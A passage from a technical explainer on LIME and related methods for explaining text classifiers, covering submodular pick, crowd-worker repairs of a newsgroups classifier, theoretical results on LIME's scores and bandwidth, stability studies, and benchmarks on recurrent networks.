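| Posting | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Host | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| God | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| none | 0.30 | 1 | 0.02 |

Deleting only "Posting" or only "Host" leaves the probability at 0.85, so a method that removes one word at a time would score both words zero. LIME also includes versions that lack both words. If each version occurs once, weighted least squares with a constant term gives "Posting" and "Host" 0.19 each and "God" −0.08. With $K = 2$, the explanation omits "God" and gives the other two words 0.20 each.

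Even in this tiny example, the surrogate fits the classifier poorly. It predicts 0.92 for the full post instead of 0.85, and it accounts for only about half of the weighted variation in the classifier's output, because a sum of word weights cannot express "either word is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly nonlinear near the text. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered versions and showing it to the user, and the package returns this figure as $R^2$. It probably gets less attention than it should, since a list of highlighted words looks the same whether $R^2$ is 0.5 or 0.95. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists five recurring problems, including poor fit and explanations that change from one run to the next.

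LIME's weights also differ from those of logistic regression in that they are changes in probability instead of log-odds and apply to a single newsgroup post. In the blog post's example, a random forest gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of atheism, and LIME assigns weights of 0.14 to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.31, and the blog post reports a result close to that.

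For a bag-of-words classifier, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once. For models that use word order, the package has another setting that scores each position separately and replaces the hidden word with a placeholder. Ribeiro and colleagues included LSTMs among the classifiers in a 2016 software demonstration. The surrogate is still a sum of word weights, so it has to divide an LSTM's response to "not bad" between "not" and "bad".

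### Choosing which posts to explain

Each explanation covers one post, so a user who wants to judge the whole classifier has to read several. Choosing the posts at random is unreliable, because even though 22 percent of the training posts contain "Posting", someone who reads the explanations of six random posts has a 23 percent chance ($0.78^6$) of never seeing the word.

Submodular pick is the attempt by Ribeiro and colleagues to recover a global view by choosing the posts more carefully. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. LIME first explains a large number of posts and stores the results in a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of word $j$ in the explanation of post $i$. Each word then gets a global importance

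$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and a set of posts $V$ gets a coverage score, the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0] \; I_j$$

For example, suppose LIME has explained four posts and given every listed word a weight of 1:

| Post | Words in the explanation | Coverage on its own | Coverage added after B |
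|---|---|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host | 3.15 | 0 |
| B | Posting, Host, Re | 4.15 | |
| C | God, Jesus | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| D | Posting, God | 3.15 | 1.41 |

The algorithm picks B first because it has the highest coverage. B contains both of A's words, so A would now add nothing. The algorithm therefore picks C next, even though C had the lowest score at the start. Finding the best possible set is computationally hard in general, but this greedy procedure always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best coverage. The guarantee holds because coverage is submodular, which means that the coverage a post would add never increases as the set grows.

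Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the idea with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature occurred in 10 percent of one class and 20 percent of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percent and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percent. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on them. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more reliably than the alternatives, and it did much better than choosing explanations at random when the user saw only a few. The simulated user recognised artificial features perfectly, so the experiment shows only that the explanations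 displayed them.

The "global view" is still a selection of local explanations. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites a 2019 argument that submodular pick is a limited guide to a model's global behaviour, and that the method of combining local explanations affects how well the combination works. The coverage formula suggests one reason: it uses absolute weights and counts a word as covered after one appearance, so a second review in which "bad" has a different effect adds no coverage for that word. This hardly matters for "Posting", which almost always signals atheism, but with an LSTM the difference between the two reviews may be exactly what a user needs to see.

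### Crowd workers as judges and editors

The human experiments used the same newsgroups data. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning compared the original SVM with the cleaned one. Each worker saw six posts, with explanations of up to six words from each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the label changes. The posts were selected either at random or by submodular pick. Each of these four combinations had 100 participants.

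Workers were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four conditions. Submodular pick helped considerably, and LIME did better than the simpler method under both ways of choosing posts. But no group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanations contributed. The best evidence on that comes from an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which participants looked at many of a newsgroups classifier's mistakes without noticing the serious problems in the data.

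In the second experiment, other workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts with ten-word explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use. The first round had ten workers, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each one, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten resulting classifiers to five new workers, which produced 50 more, and a third round produced 250 in the same way. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work.

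Accuracy improved on the religion web pages, which the workers did not know existed. With submodular pick, each path removed 200 words on average, compared with 157 for random choice. Of those 200 words, at least half of the workers chose 174 and all of them chose 68, so the result did not depend on a few perceptive people.

The workers judged words only by their meaning. This works when the fault is obvious, as people need no training to doubt that "Host" is evidence of atheism. The hotel reviews would have been harder, because "bathroom" and "floor" seem like sensible evidence of an honest review, so workers would probably have left them in.

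Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, raise a different objection to this kind of repair. Feedback on individual predictions corrects only errors related to those examples, and a series of local improvements can make the classifier worse overall. For deep networks, they instead have people look at word clouds of the phrases that activate each hidden feature and disable the features that seem irrelevant. They tested this method on convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, and described a version for bidirectional LSTMs in an appendix. In the newsgroups experiment, accuracy on the web pages rose, so the repairs did not make the classifier worse overall, but the workers were editing a model whose input features were words. In an LSTM, the same word can affect many hidden features, and removing it from the training texts also changes the context of every word around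 it.

In a third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This experiment does compare answers with and without explanations, but the same students answered both times, and being asked again may have made some of them more suspicious.

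Later work suggests that explanations may not reveal faults that nobody expects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models on datasets with planted misleading signals and ran a user study in which only one of two groups of practitioners heard about the possible signals in advance. Explanations could reveal a model's reliance on a visible signal if the practitioner already knew about it, but the methods tested could not conclusively detect unknown signals. The newsgroups workers succeeded without knowing about the headers, but they were comparing a faulty classifier with a repaired one or looking for words to delete, and either task suggests that something may be wrong.

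### What a sorted list of weights would have shown

LIME may not have been necessary to find the fault in the newsgroups data. The ELI5 tutorial trains an ordinary logistic regression on word counts from the same two groups plus two others, on computer graphics and medicine, and prints the largest weights for each. The three most negative weights for the Christianity group are

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
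| host | −1.243 |
| nntp | −1.181 |
| posting | −0.894 |

A single "NNTP-Posting-Host" line therefore lowers the score for Christianity by 3.3. At the top of the atheism list, "mathew" and "keith" have larger weights than "atheism". The model has weights for about 35,800 words, too many to read, but the fault is obvious from the first ten lines for each group.

Other linear models show similar problems. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* uses naive Bayes, which also adds up one term per word, on four groups including atheism. Its ten most informative words for atheism include "livesey", "sgi", "caltech" and "keith", which are parts of posters' names and addresses. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear ridge classifier and multiplies each weight by the word's average TF-IDF value, so that a rare word with a large weight does not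 dominate the list. "Keith" is still the strongest word for atheism, and "caltech" is fifth. Replies often quoted the address of the person they answered, so one active member's details could appear in many posts. None of these examples shows the weights of a linear SVM, but there is little reason to expect its list to be very different.

These sources also measured how much such clues helped the classifiers. After ELI5 stripped headers and signatures from the training and test posts, accuracy fell from 0.891 to 0.852. In scikit-learn's naive Bayes example, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.88 to 0.78 when only the test posts were stripped of headers, signatures and quotations. It fell to 0.73 when the training posts were stripped too, but the example also switches to another variety of naive Bayes for that test, so stripping the text may not explain the whole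 second drop. The filter is a rough heuristic, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that their classifier used the names of prolific posters even without the headers.

A linear classifier seems the better first tool for auditing a dataset. Its list of word weights covers every training post, requires no random sampling and does not depend on which posts someone chooses to explain. But the list describes only the linear classifier. Because "Posting" predicts the label, an RBF SVM or an LSTM trained on the same posts will probably use the word too, but the list can't confirm that. LIME can test this directly on the classifier that people intend to use.

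Some pipelines that end in an SVM also lose the connection between weights and words. ELI5's *TextExplainer* demonstrates LIME on a newsgroups pipeline that first compresses the word columns into a smaller set of combined features, so the SVM's weights apply to those features rather than to individual words. The weights in an LSTM's final layer don't correspond to individual words either.

An LSTM can also learn shortcuts that no list of single-word weights would contain. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted pairs of artificial words in film reviews and online comments. The order of the two words determined the label, and neither word was informative alone. An LSTM trained on a mix of ordinary and altered texts learned this shortcut and the two other kinds they tested, with at least 99.8 percent accuracy on texts whose labels followed the planted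 rule. A bag-of-words classifier cannot learn the order rule, so its weights would not reveal it. Explanation methods may not reveal shortcuts either. When Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods on LSTMs and BERT, some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts.

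## Testing LIME on linear models whose weights are known

LIME's explanations of a linear classifier can be checked, because each word's true contribution is its weight times its TF-IDF value. LIME has access only to the classifier's outputs, but if it works, it should produce the same ranking of words. The RBF classifier doesn't allow this check, because there is no independent list of what "Posting" or "Host" contributed.

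Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, argue for checks of this kind because people who apply a poorly understood explainer to a complex model can misread the model. This test is easy for LIME, though, because its surrogate is also linear. Failing would be strong evidence against LIME, but passing is only weak evidence that it works on an LSTM.

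### Recovering ten known words

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the first such test in the paper that introduced LIME. They took 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, held out 400 of each for testing, and used the rest to train a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, which labels a review through a series of yes-or-no questions about its words. They restricted both models to at most ten features for any one review, so they knew which features a correct explanation should contain. LIME then selected ten words to explain each test review, using 15,000 altered versions of it, and the researchers measured what share of the model's features were among those ten.

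The average share was above 90 percent for both models on both sets of reviews. Ten words picked at random from a review with 100 different words would recover 10 percent. The word-removal method from the crowd-worker experiment did much worse on the decision trees, because deleting one word from a tree's input often has no effect, as with "Posting" and "Host" in the three-word newsgroup post.

The measure is lenient, however. LIME lists ten words, so if a review contains only four of the model's features, the other six words can be irrelevant without penalty. The measure also ignores the size and sign of the scores, so an explanation that presented "bad" as evidence of a positive review would count as correct.

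Another experiment in the same paper depended more on the sizes of the scores. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and recorded which predictions changed when those features were removed from the review. A simulated user tried to guess which predictions would change from the explanation alone, by subtracting the scores of the untrustworthy words from LIME's sum. The guesses were better with LIME than with three alternative methods for all four models tested, including an ordinary logistic regression with no limit on its number of features.

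### A formula for LIME's scores

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out mathematically what LIME should return. Take a text with $d$ distinct words, from which LIME deletes between 1 and $d$ at random, every number being equally likely. In their notation, a version that lacks a share $t$ of the words has the proximity weight

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ is the kernel width from the previous section on a different scale ($\sigma^2 = 2\nu^2$). Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the code because the code multiplies distances by 100.

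Now suppose the classifier's output is a linear score in which word $j$ has weight $w_j$ and TF-IDF value $x_j$. With enough samples, LIME's score for the word settles near

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36 \, w_j x_j$$

and a word with zero weight gets a score of about zero. For example, let "bad" have the weight −2.0, as in the restaurant classifier, and let it occur in a longer review where its TF-IDF value is 0.12. It contributes −0.24 to the classifier's score, and LIME should report about 1.36 × (−0.24) = −0.33.

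The factor of 1.36 comes from the last step of TF-IDF, the division by the vector's length, which makes the remaining entries larger when LIME deletes other words. In versions that keep "bad", LIME has on average deleted about a third of the squared length, which multiplies the entry for "bad" by roughly $1/\sqrt{2/3} = 1.22$. In versions that keep both "bad" and some other given word, the average is a quarter, and the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{3/4} = 1.15$. Least squares combines the two as

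$$3 \times 1.22 - 2 \times 1.15 = 1.36$$

If TF-IDF did not divide by the length, both multipliers would be 1 and the result would be 3 − 2 = 1, so LIME would return the word's exact contribution. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change the signs or the ranking, which are nearly all that most users look at.

The factor is a rough estimate. Mardaoui and Garreau got 1.22 and 1.15 by applying the formula to the average deleted share instead of averaging the formula's results. They note that this always gives an underestimate. For a long text whose words have similar TF-IDF values, the exact averages are 1.33 and 1.20, which raise the factor to 1.6. But the derivation also assumes an infinite bandwidth, and an exact calculation for the same kind of text at the default bandwidth gives about 1.3.

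The two errors nearly cancel, which probably explains why 1.36 worked so well in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau drew random weights for a linear model and ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review of 29 distinct words. The scores clustered around the predicted values. They call this match surprising given their assumption about the bandwidth.

They also derived exact results for small decision trees. One of their models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave the highest score to "food", which is enough on its own, high scores to "about" and "everything", and scores near zero to the other words. They also proved that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. The results for single trees therefore also apply to sums of trees, such as random forests.

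### Probabilities and hard labels

Besides a large bandwidth, the 1.36 formula requires a text with many distinct words, none of which dominates the TF-IDF vector. The restaurant review has only five distinct words, so it is too short. LIME must also score every word instead of selecting a few first.

The most important condition in practice is that the output must be linear. The probability from a logistic regression is not linear, as the "Chicago" example in the hotel reviews showed. LIME normally explains the probability, so its score for "bad" depends on how confident the classifier is about the rest of the review, even though the weight of "bad" never changes.

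Explaining an SVM's hard label is even worse. If none of the sampled deletions changes the label, LIME is fitted to a constant output, and Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give every word a score of zero. The SVM would then seem to use no words, even though its weights can be read directly. For a clean comparison with known weights, it is therefore better to have LIME explain the raw score.

### How local a local explanation is

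LIME's explanations are supposed to describe the classifier near one text. The proximity weights show how near:

| Share of distinct words deleted | Weight at ν = 0.05 | Weight at ν = 0.25 (default) | Weight at ν = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50% | below 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 75% | below 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 90% | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

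At the default bandwidth, a version missing half of its distinct words still gets about half the weight of the full text. For long texts, the versions lack about 30 percent of the words on weighted average. Small edits are rare in the sample. If a review has 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 5,000 versions lack exactly one word, so there is probably no version that lacks only "bad".

The bandwidth matters little for a linear model, where a word contributes nearly the same amount everywhere. For other models, it determines which behaviour the explanation describes. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, showed this on artificial numerical data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a known set of three features decided the label. They trained a random forest on the data and explained it with LIME,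 which mostly named the features that separate the regions. When they cut LIME's sampling range to a tenth in one region, the three features that decide the label there ranked highest.

Changing the bandwidth can even change the sign of a word's score. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the score of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A reader would take "came" as evidence against the label or for it, depending on a setting that few users change. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

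A small bandwidth gives most versions almost no weight, so the explanation is more local but also noisier unless the user draws more samples. By the standard formula for weighted samples, 5,000 versions carry about as much information as 3,300 equally weighted ones at the default bandwidth, but only about 840 at a bandwidth of 0.05. The results of Mardaoui and Garreau's repeated runs on a decision tree were more spread out at 0.05.

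### How many samples are enough

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores approach fixed values as the number of samples $n$ grows. For a classifier whose output stays between −1 and 1, the number that guarantees this grows in proportion to

$$d^9 \, e^{10/\nu^2}$$

At the default bandwidth, $10/\nu^2$ is 160, and $e^{160}$ is about $10^{69}$. For a review of 29 distinct words, the full expression requires more than $10^{82}$ samples, while LIME draws 5,000 by default. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the explanations LIME produces in practice.

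The bound gives a number of samples that is certainly enough, but 5,000 may also be enough. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that the bound is far too pessimistic for long texts, since their predictions were as accurate for a review of 52 distinct words as for one of 29. In their experiments, the scores varied wildly with 50 samples, matched the theory well with 5,000 and were closer still with 8,000.

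Other experiments were less favorable to LIME. Zhang and colleagues used it to explain naive Bayes classifiers, running it 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts and recording the top words each time. For one post about cryptography, the top three were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another post, the words were mostly uninformative, and when the task was to separate atheism from Christianity, the top words could change between runs.

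Zhang and colleagues tested the words for plausibility, judging whether they made sense for the topic. Naive Bayes adds up one term per word, so they could have compared LIME's lists with the classifier's own terms. They might have found that the classifier did use a word that seemed uninformative. Their example of a credible explanation is also doubtful. "Sternlight" and "netcom" look like a poster's surname and an internet provider, the same kind of clue that spoiled the atheism classifier, and LIME's explanations can be stable even when the classifier is bad.

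Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the variation on longer texts and on three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT). They used the version of LIME in ELI5, and compared the explanation from 5,000 samples with explanations from between 1,000 and 7,000. They also checked how many of the top words survived when LIME explained the unchanged text again, and how many survived a small rewording of the text:

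| Texts | Average length in words | Similarity to the 5,000-sample explanation | Top words kept, same text | Top words kept, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 11 | 82.0% | 87–93% of 2 | 71–78% |
| Descriptions of symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 76–88% of 3 | 67–74% |
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 82–83% of 5 | 72–75% |

For the film reviews, nearly one of the top five words dropped out on average, although neither the text nor the classifier had changed. With fewer than about 4,000 samples, slight changes in the number of samples also produced clearly different explanations of the reviews, whereas explanations of the short texts were fairly stable with far fewer than 5,000. Burger and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of samples for each dataset, and they criticise an earlier study that used only 500 samples for greatly overestimating LIME's instability.

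### Small rewordings

The last column of the table comes from an algorithm that searches for rewordings that change the explanation as much as possible. It may replace up to a tenth of the words, or three in a short text. It must keep the predicted label and stay close to the original meaning, and it does not replace the most important words. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

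The transformer may have relied less on "joint" after the rewording, so LIME may not be at fault. Testing a linear classifier would separate the two possibilities. Changing "gets" to "becomes" would replace one term of the sum and slightly alter the TF-IDF divisor. The divisor rescales all the other terms equally, so the true ranking of the other words could not change, and any change in LIME's ranking of them would have to come from LIME. Burger and colleagues tested no linear classifier, but Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that LIME can be stable on linear models and is not always stable on nonlinear ones.

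The size of the problem also depends on how one compares two lists of words. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, repeated the attack on DistilBERT with nine measures of similarity. An attack succeeded if it pushed the similarity below a threshold. With a threshold of 50 percent on the symptom descriptions, the success rates included:

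| Measure of similarity | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, which compares the order of the words | 100% |
| Jaccard index, the share of words that the lists have in common | 98% |
| Rank-biased overlap, in its least top-heavy version | 8% |
| Jaccard index, weighted | 2% |

Kendall's tau was so sensitive that LIME's randomness alone was enough to make the attacks succeed. Strict matching of words also exaggerates the differences between explanations. In one example, the algorithm changed "vomit" to "puked", and the new word ranked third in the explanation, just as the old one had. A person would see no real difference, but under most measures it counts as a disagreement. The 2025 paper proposes giving partial credit for synonyms and concludes that some earlier findings of instability may be inaccurate.

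### Attempts to stabilise LIME

Fixing the random seed makes every run of LIME identical, but this only hides the variation, because another seed would give a different explanation. Drawing more samples reduces the variation. Random error in a least-squares fit shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs of the classifier.

For long documents, this can take too much computation. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) explained predictions on about 13,000 pathology reports for each of two cancers. They had used LIME in earlier work but found that getting stable results on such long texts took a lot of computing. They switched to multiplying each word's input by the gradient of the output, which requires access to the network's internals.

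Several variants of LIME are designed to get more out of each sample, and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) describes how they differ. GLIME builds the proximity weight into the sampling, so it rarely draws versions of the text that would get almost no weight. US-LIME prioritizes versions that are close to both the original text and the classifier's decision boundary. BayesLIME and BayLIME attach an uncertainty to each score, which shows the reader when the order of two words may be due to chance but does not make the explanation more stable. For explaining language models, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) uses a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with the number of input features.

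Better sampling makes LIME converge faster, but the explanation it converges to still depends on the kernel width, and that dependence is arguably the deeper problem. *Regional Explanations* (April 2026) still listed both the choice of kernel width and the variation between runs among LIME's limitations.

Another weakness of LIME is that deleting words at random produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and a classifier's output on such text may be unreliable. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with other words, so that each altered version reads naturally. Half of the replacements are meant to preserve the label and half to push towards another one. Twenty versions per text are enough, compared with LIME's 5,000, but each requires a call to a large language model.

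The tests of LIME-LLM used BERT classifiers and 150 texts in which people had marked the important words. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. LIME-LLM beat LIME by 34 percent on film reviews, 87 percent on hate speech and 135 percent on ungrammatical sentences. Those gains start from a very low base, since LIME-LLM's scores of 0.681 on the film reviews and 0.598 on the ungrammatical sentences imply that LIME scored about 0.51, roughly chance, and 0.25, well below it. The score measures agreement with people, not with the classifier. Running both methods on a linear model with known weights would show whether natural-sounding replacements make the explanations more faithful.

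A quicker safeguard is to measure LIME's noise and report it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (November 2026) used numerical data to examine whether grouping numbers into ranges before training changes the explanations. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but only two of the changes were larger than the difference between repeated runs with nothing altered. The study recommends reporting this run-to-run difference with any claim that something has changed an explanation, since measuring it takes only a few extra runs. The same check works for a single review. If "bad" ranks third and "slow" fourth, ten runs with different seeds will show whether they keep that order.

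## Applying LIME to recurrent networks: negation, pasted documents and verb agreement

LIME explains a prediction as a sum of word weights. This suits a linear classifier better than an LSTM, where the effect of "good" can change if "not" comes before it. LIME also runs the network on texts with words removed, and a network trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to them.

### A linear surrogate for "not good"

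Suppose an LSTM gives four texts the probabilities of a positive label shown in the table below (the numbers are invented). A linear surrogate that weights the four texts equally has a constant of 0.65, a weight of −0.5 for "not" and a weight of +0.1 for "good".

| Text | LSTM | Surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
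| (empty) | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

In the surrogate, "good" is weak evidence for a positive label. Occlusion, which removes one word at a time from the full text, gives "good" the opposite sign. Removing "good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3, so its score is −0.2. The score for "not" is −0.8.

The signs differ because the two methods make different comparisons. "Good" adds 0.4 to the probability when "not" is absent and subtracts 0.2 when "not" is present. Occlusion uses only the second effect, while the surrogate averages the two and gets 0.1. A reader could not tell from either number that "good" is strong praise that "not" reverses.

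An exact formula for the four probabilities needs a term for the pair:

$$p = 0.5 - 0.2\,n + 0.4\,g - 0.6\,ng$$

Here $n$ and $g$ are 1 if "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise. The −0.6 is the interaction, and a list of single-word scores has no entry for it. Occlusion includes the full −0.6 in each word's score, so the scores add up to −1.0, although "not good" is only 0.4 less likely to be positive than the empty text. The surrogate includes half in each score, as Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) do, and its scores add up to the correct −0.4. But its prediction for every text is still off by a quarter of the interaction. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with "not interesting". Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score, Shapley values divide the phrase's score between its words, and neither shows how the words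 combine.

The kernel width can also change the sign of a word's score, as it did for "came" in Mardaoui and Garreau's example. With the kernel from the three-word newsgroup example, and each text occurring once, "not good" has a weight of 1, the two single words 0.71 each and the empty text 0.02. The empty text then has almost no effect on the surrogate, and "good" gets a score of −0.18.

Counting word pairs helps a surrogate as much as it helps a linear classifier. The surrogate in ELI5's *black box text classifiers* counts them, so "not good" can get its own weight, but the longer phrase "not at all good" cannot.

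### What the network reads when LIME deletes a word

By default, LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, which suits a bag-of-words model better than an LSTM. In "Good food, not bad, not expensive", the two uses of "not" share one score although they modify different words. Deletion also joins the words on either side of the gap, so removing "at all" from "not at all bad" produces a new phrase, "not bad".

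LIME's bow=False setting, intended for models that use word order, avoids both problems by treating each position separately and replacing each removed word with the string "UNKWORDZ". Two toolkits that build on LIME, DIANNA (*Source code for lime_text*) and ferret, use this setting instead of the default. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyses a mixture of the two settings, in which a placeholder replaces all occurrences of a word. The networks in two papers that both report results for "LIME" may therefore have received quite different texts.

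The effect of "UNKWORDZ" depends on how the network handles words outside its vocabulary. Many systems map every unfamiliar string to one "unknown" vector, learned from rare words in the training texts. Others drop unfamiliar strings, so replacing a word with "UNKWORDZ" has the same effect as deleting it.

None of these settings reliably produces normal English. One altered text on the ELI5 page contains little more than "tech to mention" and "had kidney". Such fragments are fairly harmless for a linear classifier, which still sums the remaining terms, apart from changes in the TF-IDF divisor. An LSTM's gates respond to sequences and were trained on intact sentences, so its output for a fragment may partly reflect the damage to the sentence instead of the loss of a particular word.

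*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier gives a 0.979 probability of being positive. Blanking the second comma lowers the probability to 0.890, but replacing it with "a" lowers it only to 0.977, which suggests that the blank, rather than the loss of the comma, caused most of the drop.

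They warn that networks tend to be less confident about texts unlike their training data, which inflates the scores of unimportant words. But networks can also stay confident about such texts. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes removing unimportant words one by one for as long as the prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained, and the text made no sense to people, yet the models were as confident as before. So a high probability doesn't show that a network can handle an altered text sensibly.

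### Documents pasted together

An LSTM has no true word scores to compare explanations against. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) therefore built tests in which the location of the evidence is roughly known.

For the first test, they shuffled the sentences of their test texts, pasted them together in groups of ten and had a network classify each resulting document. If the network assigns the label "electronics", the word that an explanation method scores highest for that label should come from a post about electronics. The method's accuracy is the share of documents in which the top-scoring word comes from a post with the assigned label. The test requires no human annotation, and each sentence stays intact, although the document makes no sense.

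The texts were Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and posts from 20 Newsgroups without headers, footers and quotations. Poerner and colleagues trained five networks on each collection: a bidirectional LSTM, a bidirectional GRU (a similar network with fewer gates), two quasi-recurrent networks (which use convolutions with a simpler form of recurrence) and an ordinary convolutional network. The LSTM correctly classified 96.5 percent of normal Yelp test reviews and 73.0 percent of newsgroup posts. For the explanation test, the researchers discarded pasted documents whose predicted label matched none of the sentences. This removed 14 to 20 percent of the newsgroup documents and almost none of the Yelp ones.

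The document a sentence came from does not always show which class the sentence supports, since a positive review may contain a complaint and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes the absolute accuracies unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

LIMSSE is a variant of LIME for networks that use word order. Its developers considered LIME's usual sampling unsuitable for such networks, so LIMSSE samples substrings instead. It picks a length from one to six words and a random starting point, then runs the network on that substring alone. After 3,000 such runs, it fits a linear model with one weight per word position. In one version the linear model is fitted to the network's label, in another to its raw class score, and in a third to its probability.

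Substrings have no gaps, so the LSTM receives "was not good" instead of a random selection of words. Neighbouring words otherwise appear together about as often as in LIME's samples. In the middle of a long text, about 71 percent of the substrings that contain "good" also contain a "not" directly before it, compared with about 67 percent under LIME's random deletion, before proximity weighting. Two words six or more positions apart never occur in the same substring, whereas distance does not affect how often random deletion keeps both.

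### The number of a verb

In the second test, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. The answer often depends on words far from the verb. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject is "link", so an explanation counts as correct if "link" gets the highest score. For this test, Poerner and colleagues trained recurrent networks that read only from left to right. The LSTM, with a hidden state of 50 entries, predicted the verb's number correctly in 99.0 percent of cases.

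The table gives the percentage of LSTM explanations whose top word met each test. The third column uses newsgroup posts on medicine and electronics in which people had marked the relevant words. The last column covers only correct predictions of the verb's number.

| Method | Pasted Yelp reviews | Pasted newsgroup posts | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, unsigned | 67 | 25 | 7 | 63 |
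| Gradient × embedding | 81 | 59 | 14 | 73 |
| Integrated gradient × embedding | 85 | 60 | 21 | 78 |
| Deleting one word | 85 | 54 | 33 | 79 |
| Deleting seven words | 91 | 77 | 44 | 66 |
| Blanking one word | 74 | 60 | 19 | 86 |
| Blanking seven words | 93 | 74 | 43 | 63 |
| Cell decomposition | 92 | 77 | 72 | 86 |
| LRP | 91 | 79 | 74 | 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 94 | 78 | 70 | 85 |
| LIMSSE on the label | 83 | 78 | 53 | 44 |
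| LIMSSE on the class score | 93 | 83 | 76 | 67 |
| LIMSSE on the probability | 85 | 83 | 74 | 67 |
| Random word | 70 | 22 | 6 | 27 |
| Word just before the verb | | | | 66 |

Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in a word's embedding. The integrated version averages these responses along a path from a blank text to the real one. Cell decomposition, LRP and DeepLIFT trace the class score back through the network's equations.

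On the newsgroup posts, LIMSSE did best, provided it imitated the classifier's numerical output rather than just its predicted label. Removing seven neighbouring words at once also worked much better there than removing one, probably because several words often gave the same evidence, as "Posting" and "Host" did. The Yelp test distinguishes the methods less clearly, because even a randomly chosen word comes from a sentence with the right label 70 percent of the time.

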